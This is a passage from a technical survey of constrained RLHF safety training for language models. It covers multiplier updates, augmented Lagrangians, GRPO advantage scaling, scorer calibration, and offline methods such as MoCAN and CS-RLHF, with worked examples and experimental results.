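ADRC was best in all eight comparisons, but for DDPG and TD3 on RacecarGoal its lead was no larger than the variation between runs. Much of the benefit seems to come from gradually tightening the budget. In a separate PPO test on RacecarGoal, the full method was over budget 33% of the time, and removing the tightening schedule raised that to 65%. Such a schedule would be easy to add to a language-model run because it only changes the value of d at each step.

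The claim that ADRC is robust to its settings is less well supported. In the same task, raising its proportional gain from 0.01 to 1 increased the share of training spent over budget from 20% to 70%. That is still below PID control's 79%, but the choice of gain would matter a great deal to anyone using the method.

### Augmented Lagrangians

The augmented Lagrangian method dates from 1969 and adds a quadratic penalty for breaking the limit. If ρ is the strength of that penalty, the policy trains as though the multiplier were

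max(0, λ + ρ(E[c] − d)).

With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the effective multiplier is 2 when the policy is 2 points over budget and 0.5 when it is 1 point under. When the policy is 2 or more points under, the effective multiplier is zero and training no longer pushes the policy toward safety.

The quadratic penalty can also fix a problem that slower steps can't. Without a KL penalty, every policy in the earlier two-response example scores the same at λ*. Adding the quadratic term with any ρ above zero leaves only one maximum, the policy that gives the harmful response 20% of the time, exactly on budget. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien describe the general case. In a non-convex problem, a good constrained solution may not be a maximum of the ordinary Lagrangian, in which case plain updates can't settle there. Under regularity conditions, adding a large enough quadratic penalty makes that solution a maximum.

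The effective multiplier above is λ plus a term proportional to the excess, as in a PID controller without its derivative term. An optimistic update of λ adds the change in the excess at each step, and those changes add up to the same proportional term. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien showed that optimistic multiplier updates and the augmented Lagrangian can produce the same sequence of policies for limits that the policy must meet exactly. For upper limits, they showed that the two methods converge to the same set of solutions. These results give the optimistic method a better theoretical basis when only the multiplier's update is optimistic, as in the Alpaca-7B experiment.

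The equivalence holds only when the policy takes a single gradient step per multiplier update. PPO often takes several steps on each batch, and in that case Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly. Zhang, Yang and colleagues did so for control tasks in which each state has its own multiplier, and report better safety and returns than earlier methods. This line of work has not yet tested the augmented Lagrangian's value for language models.

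### Choosing step sizes

Many convergence proofs require the multiplier λ to change more slowly than the policy, but Stooke and colleagues point out that training may then go through many over-budget policies before the penalty takes full effect. In their experiments, raising λ's learning rate made the swings in cost shorter and smaller until they disappeared. At the highest learning rates, though, returns fell because λ jumped between extremes and the robots had little chance to learn the task.

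The toy problem suggests a rough upper limit for simultaneous updates, which is β divided by the variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt. In that problem, the limit is 0.05/0.21, or about 0.24. Developers can estimate this ratio from samples before training, but it is only a starting point, because PPO on a large network behaves differently from exact updates on two responses. A run of a few hundred steps may complete only one or two swings, in which case overshoot at the stopping point is a bigger worry than eventual divergence.

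Even if the policy adapts fully before every multiplier update, the multiplier can still oscillate with growing error if its step size is too large. In the toy problem, the step size would have to stay below 0.48. At 0.6, an error of 0.01 in λ would become an error of about 0.015 in the opposite direction after one update.

The logarithmic update in *Safe RLHF* makes the settings harder to choose, because its speed depends on the current value of λ. The right settings also change when the reward is rescaled, because λ* scales with the reward. If all rewards become ten times larger, the optimal policy stays the same, but λ needs steps ten times as big to behave the same way. To correct for this, Stooke and colleagues multiplied the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's size to the cost gradient's size, so that reward and cost have equal influence at λ = 1. Their robots then learned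 almost identically across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

Damping also amplifies noise. If the errors in successive batches are independent, the optimistic direction 2g_t − g_{t−1} is about 2.2 times as noisy as g_t alone. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms for this reason, but smoothing brings back some of the lag. Larger batches reduce the noise without adding lag.

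### Choosing a cap

A cap is harmless only if it is at least λ*. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* proves that restricting the multiplier to a bounded range leaves the constrained problem unchanged if that range contains an optimal multiplier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* gives a value that is always high enough:

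λ* ≤ (2/ξ)(R_max + β · log(1/p_min)),

where ξ is the slack of some policy strictly within budget and R_max bounds the reward. In the two-response example, this gives 6.7 for a λ* of 0.85. For language models the bound is much looser. With β = 0.1, a reward of at most 10, a slack of 3 and responses of 100 tokens that each have a probability of at least one in a million, it is about 99, and a cap that high would hardly restrain λ.

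For a more practical estimate, developers can train once without the limit, measure the resulting reward minus KL penalty, subtract the same quantity for a policy known to be within budget, and divide the difference by that policy's slack. In the two-response example, this gives (0.717 + 0.084)/0.2, or about 4. Real training falls short of the true optimum, so the cap needs to be somewhat higher than the estimate. The right cap also depends on the loss. Dividing by 1 + λ, as *Safe RLHF* does, raises the multiplier needed in the example from 0.85 to 1.30. A cap of 1 would be high enough for the ordinary Lagrangian, but with the division it would leave the harmful share at 27% instead of 20%.

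If λ is capped below λ*, it rises to the cap and then acts as a fixed weight too small to enforce the budget. In the two-response example, a cap of 0.5 would hold λ at 0.5, and the policy would settle at 50% harmful responses, far over the 20% limit. Because nothing would oscillate, the training curves would look better than those of a run oscillating around the correct answer. If λ stays at its cap while the average cost levels off above the budget, the cap may be too low. Raising it should then bring the cost down, unless the budget is unattainable or a biased scorer is driving λ up.

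## When the multiplier misreads harm or fails to reach the policy

A multiplier can rise and fall as designed without controlling harm. GRPO's policy update may cancel the penalty, so that λ climbs without changing the policy. Or the scorer may mismeasure average harm, so that λ rises when there is no real harm or fails to rise when there is. Damping λ or raising its cap fixes neither fault. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) reports both faults in one project, which trained a vision-language model to limit harmful answers and needless refusals.

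### How GRPO cancels the multiplier

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. This gives the response's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the response's probability. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation is exactly the size of the training update. Dividing by it therefore changes how much each prompt counts.

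In Han's setup, the reward on a harmful prompt is 1 − p, where p is the scorer's probability that the response gives real help with the harmful request. The cost is p as well, so the penalised reward is

r = 1 − p − λp = 1 − (1 + λ)p.

The multiplier λ scales both the differences between rewards and their standard deviation by 1 + λ, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of raising λ.

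| Harm probability | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 4 | GRPO advantage, either λ | Unscaled advantage, λ = 0 | Unscaled advantage, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.35 | 1.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.17 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −3.5 | −1.52 | −0.45 | −2.25 |

The standard deviation is 0.296 at λ = 0 and 1.479 at λ = 4, five times as large. GRPO still favours the safer responses, but no more strongly at λ = 4 than at λ = 0. A higher λ could have made the policy safer here only by giving harmful prompts more weight relative to benign prompts or to the KL penalty, and it does not do so.

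Han trained three policies this way with a 10% limit on harmful responses. The multiplier λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the scorer's estimate of harm stayed at 15–21%. On new prompts, 10.2% of responses were harmful, compared with 8.9% after the same training without the limit.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch doesn't help much. A larger λ then increases that standard deviation, which shrinks the advantages on benign prompts instead of enlarging those on harmful ones. In single runs, harm was 8.3% without a budget and 7.5% with one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

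The cancellation is exact only if reward and cost are the same signal. *CARGO-VL* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions from an image and a text that may contradict each other, and to abstain if both are wrong. Like Han's failed runs, it subtracted the penalties before standardising the total, but adaptive multipliers still beat fixed penalties. Answers that matched neither source fell from 19.6% to 7.3% of the questions with conflicting evidence. Each group contained only two samples, and standardising two unequal scores always gives +1 and −1, so the multipliers could change which sample scored higher but not the standardised gap between them. Changing the ranking evidently had some effect, though the fixed penalties may simply have been badly chosen.

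### Standardising reward and cost separately

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analysed the general case, with one reward R and several costs C_k. If training combines them into a total S before standardising, the effective weight on each standardised cost is

λ_k · σ_k / σ_S,

where σ_k is the standard deviation of that cost within the group and σ_S that of the total. σ_S depends on every multiplier and on how the reward and costs vary together. Changing one multiplier therefore changes the effective weights on the reward and on all the other costs.

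Within a group, this shared denominator can't alter the balance between reward and cost, because it divides both. The problem is that the denominator differs between groups. If every response to a prompt earns the same task reward and one cost has a weight of only 0.01, only the penalty varies, so standardising enlarges it as if its weight were 1. In a group where the task reward varies a lot, the same penalty nearly vanishes.

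Their method, Constrained GRPO, standardises the reward and each cost separately, then weights and adds them:

A = λ_R · z(R) − Σ λ_k · z(C_k),

where z subtracts the group's average and divides by that component's own standard deviation. With Han's harmful prompts and a reward weight of 1, this gives −(1 + λ) · z(p), so the advantages at λ = 4 are five times those at λ = 0.

Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that standardising costs within each group doesn't reproduce the original Lagrangian. If one response in a group of 16 breaks a rule, its standardised cost is 3.9, but if eight break it, each has a standardised cost of 1. The same λ therefore penalises a lone violation almost four times as heavily as each of the eight. A run that settles can still meet its budget, because the multiplier update uses the plain average cost. However, the policy may give up reward on different prompts than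 it would under the original Lagrangian.

The researchers first compared combining the signals before standardising them with standardising each one separately. They used a 10 × 10 gridworld where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or draining its battery, and the limit for each type of violation was 1%. Combining first pushed violations almost to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small, and the agent reached the goal less often. Separate standardisation let violations rise toward the limit, which freed the agent to pursue the goal. Its results were also more consistent across five seeds. In runs with fixed weights, combining first almost eliminated lava visits even at a lava weight of 0.01. Groups in which every attempt reached the goal, or every attempt missed it, would explain this.

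They then trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on driving and school mathematics. The driving model had to follow rules on collisions, staying within the drivable area and direction of travel in 99% of scenes. In the mathematics test, the reward favoured short answers, and the constraints covered correctness and format.

| Test | PPO with multipliers | GRPO, combined first | GRPO, standardised separately |
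|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score, real scenes | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.774 |
| Driving score, synthetic scenes | 0.536 | 0.436 | 0.516 |
| Mathematics, 1.5B model | 60.4% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| Mathematics, 3B model | 64.2% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| Mathematics, 7B model | 89.1% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

The fault is clearest in the driving runs. When the signals were combined before standardisation, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, yet compliance stayed below 99%. The car's progress along the route kept improving, although its weight was close to zero. When each signal was standardised separately, compliance improved within the first 1,000 steps and progress fell along with its weight. In mathematics, the 7B model trained on combined signals wrote answers averaging 120 tokens, compared with 257 for the one trained on separate signals. Combining the signals had apparently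 let the reward for brevity outweigh the reward for correctness.

Standardising the reward and costs separately beat combining them first in every row of the results, but it didn't always beat PPO, which needs an extra value network. It also didn't guarantee that the limits held on new data. The mathematics models met their correctness targets of 75%, 90% and 95% in training, but all missed them on the test set. On real driving scenes, the best GRPO model stayed on the drivable area 92.8% of the time, well short of the 99% target. Because the method's weights on reward and costs sum to one, a limit that can't be met can take up most of the weight. Girgis and colleagues warn that progress on the other limits could then stall.

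### Leaving advantages unscaled

A simpler repair is to subtract the group average and skip the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. With this change, every advantage in the four-response example is five times as large at λ = 4 as at λ = 0, as the last two columns show.

This version follows the Lagrangian itself. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected update equals the Lagrangian's gradient times 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of responses in a group. The factor arises because each response's score is included in the average that training subtracts from it. With four responses, the factor is 0.75, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets. The result holds at the start of each batch, before clipping has any effect.

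Subtracting the average can still remove the penalty. Lamb and colleagues trained agents to finish tasks within an allowance of tokens, tool calls or steps, and limited how often the agents overspent. If every attempt in a group overspends, a yes-or-no cost is the same for all of them, so subtracting the average cancels it, however large λ is. If every attempt also fails the task, the group contributes nothing to training. The researchers therefore added a second penalty that grows with the size of the overspend. A graded harm score serves the same purpose in constrained RLHF.

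To deal with uninformative groups, Han filtered 598 harmful candidate prompts, keeping the 130 for which four samples from the starting model included both harmful and harmless responses. Han trained on 120 of these.

Unscaled advantages also tend to be smaller. In the example at λ = 0, the safest response has an advantage of 0.35 instead of 1.18, so the policy moves less per step at the same learning rate. A fair test of a budget with unscaled advantages therefore needs a baseline that also uses them.

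### A scorer with the wrong average

Even if λ reaches the policy, its value depends on the scorer's average output, whereas developers usually test how well scorers rank responses. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a random harmful response scores higher than a random harmless one. Cubing every harm probability leaves the AUROC unchanged because the order stays the same, but it lowers the average, since a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.125. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot arms with separately standardised rewards and costs, reports an AUROC of 91–97% for its collision predictor. The chosen policy's predicted cost was 0.101 against a budget of 0.2, but the paper cautions that this doesn't show that the policy meets the real safety limit.

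Let h be the true rate of harmful responses and b the scorer's bias, so that the measured average is h + b. Han shows that the multiplier can come to rest in three states:

| State | Multiplier | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Interior | Between zero and the cap | Exactly d − b |
| Inactive | Zero | At most d − b |
| Saturated | At the cap | At least d − b |

When λ is between its bounds, it stops changing only if the measured average, h + b, equals the budget d. It can stay at zero only if the measured average is at or below d, and at the cap only if the average is at or above d.

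Han scored responses with a frozen 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, which was prompted with a yes-or-no question about each response. The score came from the probability it assigned to each answer. The scorer ranked harmful responses well, with an AUROC of 0.84–0.90, but on benign prompts its average probability of refusal was 18%, compared with a true rate of about 2%. With this bias of +0.16 and a budget of 0.10, λ could settle only at a true refusal rate of −0.06, which is impossible. Even a policy that never refused would measure 16%, above the budget, so λ has to rise.

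A measured refusal rate of 18% is 0.08 over budget. With Han's step size of 0.5, each update would add about 0.04 to the refusal multiplier, or about 3.2 over the 80 steps of training. In Han's first run, the multiplier reached 2.8 and was still rising. Because the model hardly ever refused, this pressure against refusing was needless, and it worked against the limit on harmful answers.

An underestimate is harder to notice. With a bias of −0.05, λ can settle while 15% of responses are harmful, because the measured rate is exactly 10%. If the true rate is already below 15%, λ stays at zero.

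To isolate this effect, Han switched to Jev, a scorer built to return calibrated probabilities, and distorted its scores without changing their order. The distortion applied to the penalty and the multiplier update but not to the base reward. Han first raised each probability to the power 0.3, which turns 0.1 into 0.50. Both multipliers climbed to their cap of 10 in all three runs, and harm on new prompts averaged 7.1%, a result set by the cap rather than the budget. Cubing the probabilities returned the harm multiplier to zero in every run and left harm at 12.2%, no better than without a budget. Since both distortions preserved the ranking, the difference came only from the size of the scores.

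This fault doesn't depend on GRPO. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* tested text models trained with Safe RLHF's multiplier method and replaced only the cost model. The share of safe responses to 200 jailbreak prompts rose from 57% to 71%, and the share that were both safe and helpful rose from 47% to 64.5%. The new cost model had been trained on different data, including jailbreaks, so better ranking may account for part of the gain.

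### Correcting the level without losing the ranking

Han corrected the scorer with a calibration map, a function that converts the scorer's probabilities into values whose average matches the true rate. To fit the map, Han sampled responses to training prompts throughout a run without a budget and had a larger language model label them. With about 200 labels per question, the map reduced both biases to roughly 0.01 on held-out labels. The map is isotonic, meaning it never reverses the order of two scores, but it rises in steps and can give nearby scores the same value.

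Sampling throughout a run matters because bias changes as the policy does. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relation for a yes-or-no judge:

measured rate = q₁h + (1 − q₀)(1 − h),

where q₁ is the share of harmful responses it flags and q₀ the share of harmless ones it passes. In the earlier example of a scorer that gets 15% of responses wrong, both are 85%, and a policy with a 2% harm rate measures 16.4%. But a policy that is harmful half the time measures 50%, with no bias at all. Labels from such a starting policy would suggest that the judge needed no correction. In Han's runs, the refusal bias stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 throughout, but the scorer underestimated harm by 0.24 early on and by only 0.02 over the whole run.

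For a yes-or-no judge, developers can solve the relation for h, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does for evaluation:

h = (measured rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With the same 85% accuracy, a true rate of 10% is measured as 22%, so a budget of 22% on the measured rate would enforce a 10% limit on the true rate. The correction fails if q₀ or q₁ changes, and q₁ may well fall during training because the policy can drift toward harmful responses that the judge misses.

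Han's method, two-channel constrained GRPO, applies the map to the multiplier update and the penalty but not to the base reward. If m(p) is the mapped probability, the reward on a harmful prompt is

r = 1 − p − λ · m(p).

The penalty and the limit then refer to the same quantity, while the base reward keeps the fine distinctions in the raw score. Suppose two responses have raw harm probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, the map turns both into 0.2, and λ is 2. With the raw score in the base reward, their rewards are 0.3 and 0.1, so the safer response still earns more. If the base reward also used the mapped value, both would earn 0.4, and training would no longer favor the safer response.

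When Han also put the map into the base reward, harm on new prompts rose from 5.7% to 7.0% with Jev as the scorer. With the open scorer and a smooth map, harm also rose, from 7.6% to 8.7%. A smooth map creates no ties, so ties can't be the whole explanation, though each comparison used only one run per setting.

### What the two repairs achieved

Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, for 80 steps with four samples per prompt. The limits were 10% each for harmful answers to harmful prompts and refusals of benign ones. A separate judge, Qwen3.8-Max, evaluated the finished models on 1,037 adversarial prompts from four benchmarks, some with the harmful request hidden in the image. All figures below are averages over three seeds with the open 4B scorer.

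| Advantages | Budget | Harmful responses | Refusals of 100 benign queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | None | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Standardised separately | Uncalibrated | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Standardised separately | Calibrated | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Unscaled | None | 13.1% | 2.3% |
| Unscaled | Uncalibrated | 11.9% | 1.3% |
| Unscaled | Calibrated | 6.1% | 4.0% |

Without a budget, separate standardisation reduces to standard GRPO, so 8.9% is the right baseline for both rows below it. The base reward already discouraged harm in every run. The untrained model gave harmful responses to 17.1% of the prompts, and training without a budget roughly halved that. The calibrated budget nearly halved it again and did better than standard GRPO with every seed.

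Part of the gain came from removing the mistaken pressure against refusals. With unscaled advantages, dropping the refusal limit while leaving the harm score uncorrected reduced harm from 11.9% to 9.1%. Calibrating both scores brought it to 6.1%, so correcting the harm score also helped.

In the main comparison, over-refusal rose from 1.3% to 4.0% on 100 queries from MOSSBench, a benchmark of harmless requests that look risky. The paper's abstract gives a rate of at most 2% on 400 benign queries. That larger set appears to combine the same 100 queries with 300 safe situations from another benchmark, where the models refused fewer than 1%. Both figures are accurate, but the 4.0% figure is more informative about requests likely to trigger a needless refusal. It is still well within the 10% limit.

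Instructing the model to decline harmful requests, with no training, cut harm to 5.0%, almost as low as the calibrated budget did. But the instructed model refused 25% of the same 100 benign queries. Compared with the instruction, the budget therefore helps mostly by avoiding over-refusal.

The exact harm rates warrant caution. The judge that labelled the final responses also labelled the data for the map, which could favour the calibrated runs. To test this, Han fitted a map to labels from another model, Llama-3.3-70B, and harm with unscaled advantages was 6.6% instead of 6.1%. A human annotator found somewhat more harm than the judge did, but the calibrated model still did better. On HADES, a benchmark not used in training or calibration, the calibrated budget reduced harm from 28.9% to 12.8%, which is still over the 10% limit.

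Han also trained again with λ fixed at the value where it had settled, a test missing from *Safe RLHF*. With Jev as the scorer, an adaptive λ peaked at 2.0, settled at about 1.4 and left harm at 7.6%. Fixing λ at 2 gave 8.1%, but fixing it at 1.42 gave 12.0%, hardly better than the 12.2% without a budget. This fits the earlier suggestion that how λ changes during a short run matters, not just its final value, although the size of the gap is uncertain with one seed per setting.

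### Checks before a run

Developers can test for the cancelled penalty without training anything by computing the advantages for one group of responses to a harmful prompt at λ = 0 and again at λ = 4. If the two sets of advantages match, the multiplier can't control how strongly training discourages harm on that prompt. They can also count the groups in which every response has the same cost, since no value of λ will make a difference there.

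To check the scorer, developers need a few hundred labelled responses from the beginning, middle and end of a short run without a budget. The scorer's average minus the labelled rate gives b for each limit, and d − b is the true rate that training will push toward. If d − b is negative, λ will climb to its cap, and if it is above the policy's current rate, λ will stay at or return to zero. With 200 labels and a true rate near 10%, the labelled rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. That error is tolerable for a 10% budget but too large for a 1% budget, which needs far more labels.

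Developers should test a calibration map on labels that were not used to fit it. They should also label a fresh sample late in the constrained run, since the policy may by then produce responses unlike any in the calibration data. In one of Han's calibrated runs, the mapped averages stayed within 0.03 of the labelled rates from step 20 onward.

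## Computing the multiplier in advance or replacing it

In joint training, the policy and λ oscillate because each changes while the other is still adapting to it. Developers can avoid this by finding λ before training, or by completing a training run before each change to λ. They can also keep λ constant and penalise only the excess over the budget, or leave the model frozen and use λ to choose among its responses. All these methods still need a scorer or preference data to measure harm, so an error in the scorer's average affects them too.

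### Finding λ from the reference model's responses

The dual function depends only on how the reference policy's responses score for reward and cost. Developers can therefore estimate it, and find the λ that minimises it, before they train anything. Huang and colleagues call this one-shot alignment. Their main version, MoCAN, has four steps:

1. Sample responses from the reference policy and score each one with the reward and cost models.
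2. For a trial λ, give each response the weight exp((r − λc)/β), and use the weights to estimate the average cost of the best policy for that λ.
3. Raise λ if this average is over the budget and lower it if the average is under, until λ settles.
4. Train the policy once on r − λ*c.

In the two-response example, half the samples are harmful. At λ = 0.85, a harmful response has a weight of 1.35 and a safe one has a weight of 5.47, so harmful responses carry 20% of the total weight, as the budget allows. Developers can try another λ using only arithmetic, and they can reuse the same scores for a different budget or KL weight.

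For the last step, MoCAN uses DPO instead of PPO. It takes pairs of responses from an existing dataset and replaces the human preference labels with artificial ones. Suppose λ is 0.75, one response has reward 2 and cost 3, and the other has reward 1 and cost −1. Their combined scores are −0.25 and 1.75, so MoCAN marks the second as preferred with probability σ(2), or 88%. DPO then trains on these labels.

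Huang and colleagues tested MoCAN on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, using the scoring models released with Safe RLHF. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, computed λ for eight safety margins and trained a model with each λ. The table compares the predicted fall in average cost, relative to the reference model, with the fall on test prompts.

| λ | Predicted fall in cost | Measured fall (95% interval) |
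|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six predictions lie within the measured interval, the last one only just, and in the other two cases the model was slightly safer than predicted. This is impressive for a calculation that doesn't use the trained model. However, the predictions and measurements both relied on the same cost model, so their agreement shows that the optimisation worked, not that the models were safe by human standards. For example, when asked for a phishing email, the model trained with λ = 2 answered that "You cannot legally create" one, then described what makes such emails convincing.

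### How many responses the estimate needs

Huang and colleagues found that about 600 prompts were enough for a stable λ. The number of responses per prompt mattered more. With fewer than about 100 responses each, λ was too high, especially for large margins.

The small KL weight probably explains this. With the β of 0.1 used in these experiments, a response whose combined score is one point higher gets e^10, or about 22,000, times the weight. Unless the top scores are very close, the estimate depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. The best of 30 responses is usually less safe than the best of 128, so a smaller sample needs a higher λ to reach the same margin. If even the safest sampled responses fall short of the margin on average, no finite λ will meet it in the estimate, although a policy that favoured rarer responses might meet it in practice.

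The close match in the table may therefore be partly luck. An ideal policy at β = 0.1 could concentrate on responses too rare to appear among 128 samples, so the estimate understates how far that policy would move. DPO on a fixed set of pairs also falls short of the ideal policy. The two shortfalls may happen to be about the same size in this setup. If so, the estimate may not be as accurate with another dataset or training algorithm.

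Sampling from the reference policy also limits what anyone can prove about scoring errors. Let ε be the cost model's typical error when it compares two reference responses to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues prove that the ideal policy for the imperfect scores misses its true margin by at most

ε(1 + √M)/√2,

where M is the average of (π/π_ref)² over the reference policy's responses. In the two-response example, moving from 50% to 20% harmful responses gives M = 1.36 and a bound of about 1.5ε. A policy that always gives a response the reference policy would give once in 128 tries has M = 128, and the bound rises to 8.7ε. A scorer that is accurate on the reference model's usual responses may be wrong about the unusual ones that training favours, and no amount of ordinary reference data will reveal it.

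### When training falls short of the ideal policy

MoCAN computes λ* for the optimal policy, which a real training run may not reach. Suppose that training in the two-response example moves the log-odds of the harmful response only 80% of the way from the reference policy to the optimum. The harmful share is then 25% instead of 20%. Joint training would keep raising λ to correct the excess, but one-shot training fixes λ in advance. A developer has to measure the finished model and, if it is over budget, train again with a higher λ.

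Huang and colleagues also compared MoCAN with other methods, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. At any given level of helpfulness, the MoCAN models were the safest. The comparison somewhat favours MoCAN, because it includes MoCAN models for a range of λ values but only one Safe RLHF model, the released Beaver-v1 from the first of three rounds. The other baselines were DPO models that Huang and colleagues had trained for either helpfulness or safety alone.

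Each MoCAN model took about 15 hours to train on one A6000 GPU. The paper estimates a saving of 25% or more over earlier methods, based partly on a guess that Safe RLHF takes 40 to 60 hours. By the figures given earlier, a Safe RLHF round takes 10 to 20 hours on eight GPUs, or 80 to 160 GPU-hours, so the saving may be much larger. But MoCAN trained only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to a frozen network, which save memory and time no matter how developers choose λ. Developers also have to generate and score the 128,000 reference responses once.

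### Using preferences instead of scoring models

PeCAN, the second version of one-shot alignment, needs no reward or cost model. A model trained by DPO on helpfulness comparisons contains an implicit reward, β · log(π/π_ref) plus an unknown term for each prompt. A model trained the same way on safety comparisons contains an implicit cost, which has the same form with the sign reversed. PeCAN trains both models, computes the probability each assigns to the reference model's responses, calculates λ from the resulting log-ratios, and then trains a third model on relabelled pairs.

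An absolute budget would be impossible to apply because the prompt terms are unknown. PeCAN instead sets a margin over the reference policy, so the terms cancel. However, the margin is measured in log-probability ratios, which are even harder to relate to a rate of harmful responses than a cost model's scores are.

PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN in the GPT-4 Turbo comparisons. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the two preliminary models, whose log-probabilities predicted human choices less reliably than the scoring models did. They didn't test whether PeCAN's models met their margins, so the evidence that it enforces a limit is much weaker than for MoCAN. PeCAN is mainly useful to developers who have comparisons but no scoring models, or who already have two suitable DPO models, which can have different KL weights in a variant of the method.

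### Retraining for each value of λ

Another way to correct a training shortfall is to keep the feedback but update λ less often. Developers train a policy almost to completion for the current λ, measure its average cost, adjust λ and train again. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* describes a 2025 method of this kind, which alternates between maximising the Lagrangian over the network's weights and taking a step in λ. Theoretical analysis shows that this method can find the best constrained policy up to an error that depends on the parametrisation gap.

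In the two-response example, starting from λ = 0 with a step size of 0.5, the first four policies give harmful responses 88%, 33%, 23% and 21% of the time. If training again moves the log-odds only 80% of the way, the procedure compensates by raising λ to 0.93 instead of 0.85, and the policy still ends on budget. One-shot training can't make this correction, but four runs take about four times as much compute as one, and the multiplier can overshoot if its step size is too large.

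Constrained DPO (2024) follows the same loop with preference training. For each λ, it relabels pairs of responses by their combined score, as MoCAN does, trains the policy on them with DPO, and uses that policy's average cost to update λ. This avoids online reinforcement learning, but the method still has a multiplier and needs a new policy for every value of λ. Huang and colleagues also criticise it for letting λ go negative.

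Huang and colleagues argue that this training is mostly wasted, because the reweighted reference samples give the slope of the dual function without it. The samples do give the slope for the ideal policy, but the loop measures the trained network, which may be worth the extra runs in practice. A sensible compromise is to compute λ offline, train once, and retrain only if the measured cost misses the budget.

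### Training for helpfulness first and safety second

The optimal constrained policy is the reward-trained policy reweighted by exp(−λ*c/β). Stepwise alignment (SACPO), by Wachi and colleagues, uses this formula to split training into two runs. The first run applies DPO to helpfulness comparisons. The second starts from the resulting model, which also becomes the reference policy, and applies DPO to safety comparisons with a KL weight of β/λ. Minimising cost with that KL weight gives a policy of the form in the formula.

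With the example's β of 0.5 and λ* of 0.85, the second run needs a KL weight of about 0.59. A smaller weight makes the final model safer than the budget requires, and a larger one leaves it over budget. The multiplier therefore remains as a setting that developers choose by hand.

Neither of the two runs measures average cost or uses d. Huang and colleagues object that SACPO sets λ conservatively and so may not solve the original constrained problem. Developers can train the second stage at several values of β/λ and keep the most helpful model that passes a separate safety test, but setting a budget was supposed to make this search unnecessary. Developers who have scoring models could also use MoCAN to calculate λ offline.

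SafeDPO, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2025, is another attempt to remove reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes it as a direct variant of Safe RLHF that solves the safety-constrained problem by supervised learning. Methods like SafeDPO and SACPO train on fixed pairs of responses, which makes them simple to run but unable to adapt to new kinds of harmful responses that the policy learns during training.

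### A fixed penalty on the excess

Instead of finding the right λ, developers can change the penalty so that a whole range of values works. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes a method called CS-RLHF, which maximises

E[r] − λ · max(0, E[c] − d),

with a constant λ and the usual KL penalty. The ordinary Lagrangian rewards a policy for going below the budget, whereas this penalty is zero for any policy within it. The table shows the difference in the two-response example, where the budget allows 20% harmful responses.

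| λ | Harmful share, ordinary penalty | Harmful share, penalty on excess only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 12% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 20% |
| 3 | under 0.01% | 20% |

When the harmful share is below 20%, there is no penalty, so training for reward pushes it up. Above 20%, each further percentage point adds 0.02 to the average cost and, near the budget, raises the reward minus the KL penalty by about 0.017. If λ is above 0.85, the penalty on the extra cost outweighs that gain, so the policy settles exactly on the budget. If λ is below 0.85, the policy ends over budget, as it would with an ordinary fixed weight.

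Mathematicians call a penalty exact if a finite weight gives the true constrained optimum. Write F(π) for the reward minus the KL penalty. If λ is at least λ*, then for every policy π

F(π) − λ · max(0, E[c] − d) ≤ F(π) − λ*(E[c] − d) ≤ F(π*).

The first step holds because increasing the weight on the excess and removing the bonus for slack can each only lower the score. The second step is the saddle-point property. The optimal constrained policy π* scores F(π*), so no policy scores higher. A developer therefore needs only an upper bound on λ*, and any value high enough to be a harmless cap in joint training will work.

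This approach can also work when the network can't represent every policy. In the earlier case, where the network can produce harmful responses only 10% or 50% of the time, the penalty on the excess selects the 10% policy for every λ above about 0.97. With a large enough λ, this penalty selects the most rewarding policy within budget that the network can represent, whereas a large ordinary penalty selects the safest.

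### How much CS-RLHF certifies

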